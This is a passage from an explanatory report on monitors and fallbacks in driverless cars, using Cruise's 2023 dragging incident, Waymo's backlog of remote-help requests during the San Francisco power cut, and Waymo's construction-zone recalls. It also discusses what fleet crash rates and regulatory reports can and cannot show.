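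The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was probably another case of a system following a design that did not fit the situation. The monitor correctly detected a collision, and the fallback started immediately. The system would have passed a test that checked only those two steps, or only whether the car ended up stationary at the roadside. Koopman points out that reaching a "minimal risk condition" does not necessarily minimize risk.

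Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled all 950 copies of the software. With the corrected version, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. A repair must handle the scenario that prompted it, but doing so is weak evidence that the software would handle other collisions in which moving the car would be dangerous.

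Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision. Companies have a reason not to wait, since Cruise had already drawn criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

### Waymo: too many cars waiting at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

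Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

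*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the city's transport planners at SFCTA, gives a harsher account. It reports that stopped cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires and delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than individual cars, but its count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage.

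Asking staff for help is a reasonable fallback when one car has trouble, but it becomes much less reliable when a single cause affects hundreds of cars that depend on the same staff. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next request will take 15 minutes to answer. A company could truthfully report that staff answered 99% of the year's requests promptly, even if nearly all the late answers came on one evening.

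A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is badly suited to this.

Waymo told the commission that, unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can always be certain whether a stopped car needed the help it received. Some of the 1,593 stops may have been in ordinary traffic jams. The company has since introduced alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. Fewer requests should mean fewer blocked junctions, but also fewer chances for a person to correct a car that has misread a junction.

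### Waymo: construction zones on freeways

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how its cars repeatedly failed to detect and respond to entering closed freeway lanes. These lanes are outside the cars' operational design domain, so a monitor should detect the entry and respond.

- In April 2026, in six events on two days, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.
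- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again.
- On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June with software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed down when it suspected one.
- From 11 November, California's DMV banned the company's cars from the state's freeways.

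*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two recent incidents that the DMV cited. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department concluded that the earlier corrections had not stopped Waymo's cars from entering construction zones. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance.

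Waymo said that in the May events the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A better detector would help with the second problem, but a car that recognises the cones and still prioritises another hazard needs different rules for choosing its response. The public account does not show how many of the seven cars had each problem.

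Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall in which the fallback was too weak. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down without stopping. Counting only detections would have overstated this monitor's reliability.

The construction-zone events also came in clusters. The 13 entries that led to the June recall happened on only three days, and cars with the same software probably met the same closures. A month without an entry could therefore mean that the new software worked, or that few cars met a closure it would have mishandled. To tell which, the company would need to count how many closures its cars approached and handled correctly.

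In both the power cut and the construction zones, people at the company took the cars off the affected roads as the last fallback. That limits further harm once somebody has noticed a pattern, but it is too slow to protect the first car that drives into a closure.

### What a fleet's crash rate can show

These incidents come from a fleet with a very good crash record. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Injury crashes are common enough that this distance provides much stronger evidence than any monitor test described so far.

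However, the comparison measures the whole vehicle. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.18 times that of human drivers, and very different combinations of controller and monitor could produce that figure. The rows below are illustrative.

| Crash rate without the monitor | Coverage of monitor and fallback | Crash rate with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **1.80** | 90% | 0.18 |
| **0.36** | 50% | 0.18 |
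| **0.20** | 10% | 0.18 |

In the first row, the controller alone would crash 80% more often than human drivers, but the monitor makes the car safe. In the last row, the monitor contributes almost nothing. If a software update reduced coverage by ten percentage points, the first car's crash rate would double to 0.36, while the last car's would rise only to 0.20. Judging whether an update is dangerous therefore requires knowing how much the car depends on its monitor.

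To estimate how many crashes a monitor has prevented, an analyst would need a record of each intervention, the path the controller had planned at that moment, and enough sensor data to replay the scene without the monitor. The analyst would also have to subtract crashes that the monitor caused by braking needlessly. Companies seldom publish any of this. Many also build their safety checks into several parts of the software, so even deciding what counts as the monitor would take inside knowledge.

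An average over all miles can also hide a weakness on one kind of road. A fleet that drove 5% of its miles on freeways, and was no safer there than human drivers, could still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall if it had 86% fewer on other roads. This assumes that human drivers have the same injury crash rate per mile on both. A car that blocks an ambulance or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. California's regulators could therefore accept Waymo's crash figures and still have good reason to ban its cars from freeways.

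### What companies have to report

US companies must report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, and they must file a recall report when they decide their software has a safety defect. In California, they also give the Public Utilities Commission quarterly data on long stops like those in the power cut. California's DMV updated its own rules on 28 April 2026. The changes give the department more oversight and enforcement powers, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

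Each kind of report covers a different part of a monitor's work. Crash reports can include missed detections that ended in a collision, but they leave out those that didn't. Recall reports explain particular faults, often in detail, but don't estimate how often the monitor works. The data on long stops come closest to measuring how well the fallback mode works, but they leave out brief stops in dangerous places and include some stops where the vehicle may not have needed help.

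The public also sees only part of what regulators receive. Waymo normally treats its stoppage data as confidential and released the figures for the power cut voluntarily. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic or the company's ratio of cars to remote operators. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can estimate how large a surge its staff could handle.

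A report can also leave out the fallback. Koopman found that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA described the October 2023 collision but omitted the dragging. NHTSA received a written report of the dragging only after 30 days, when California had already suspended the company's permits.
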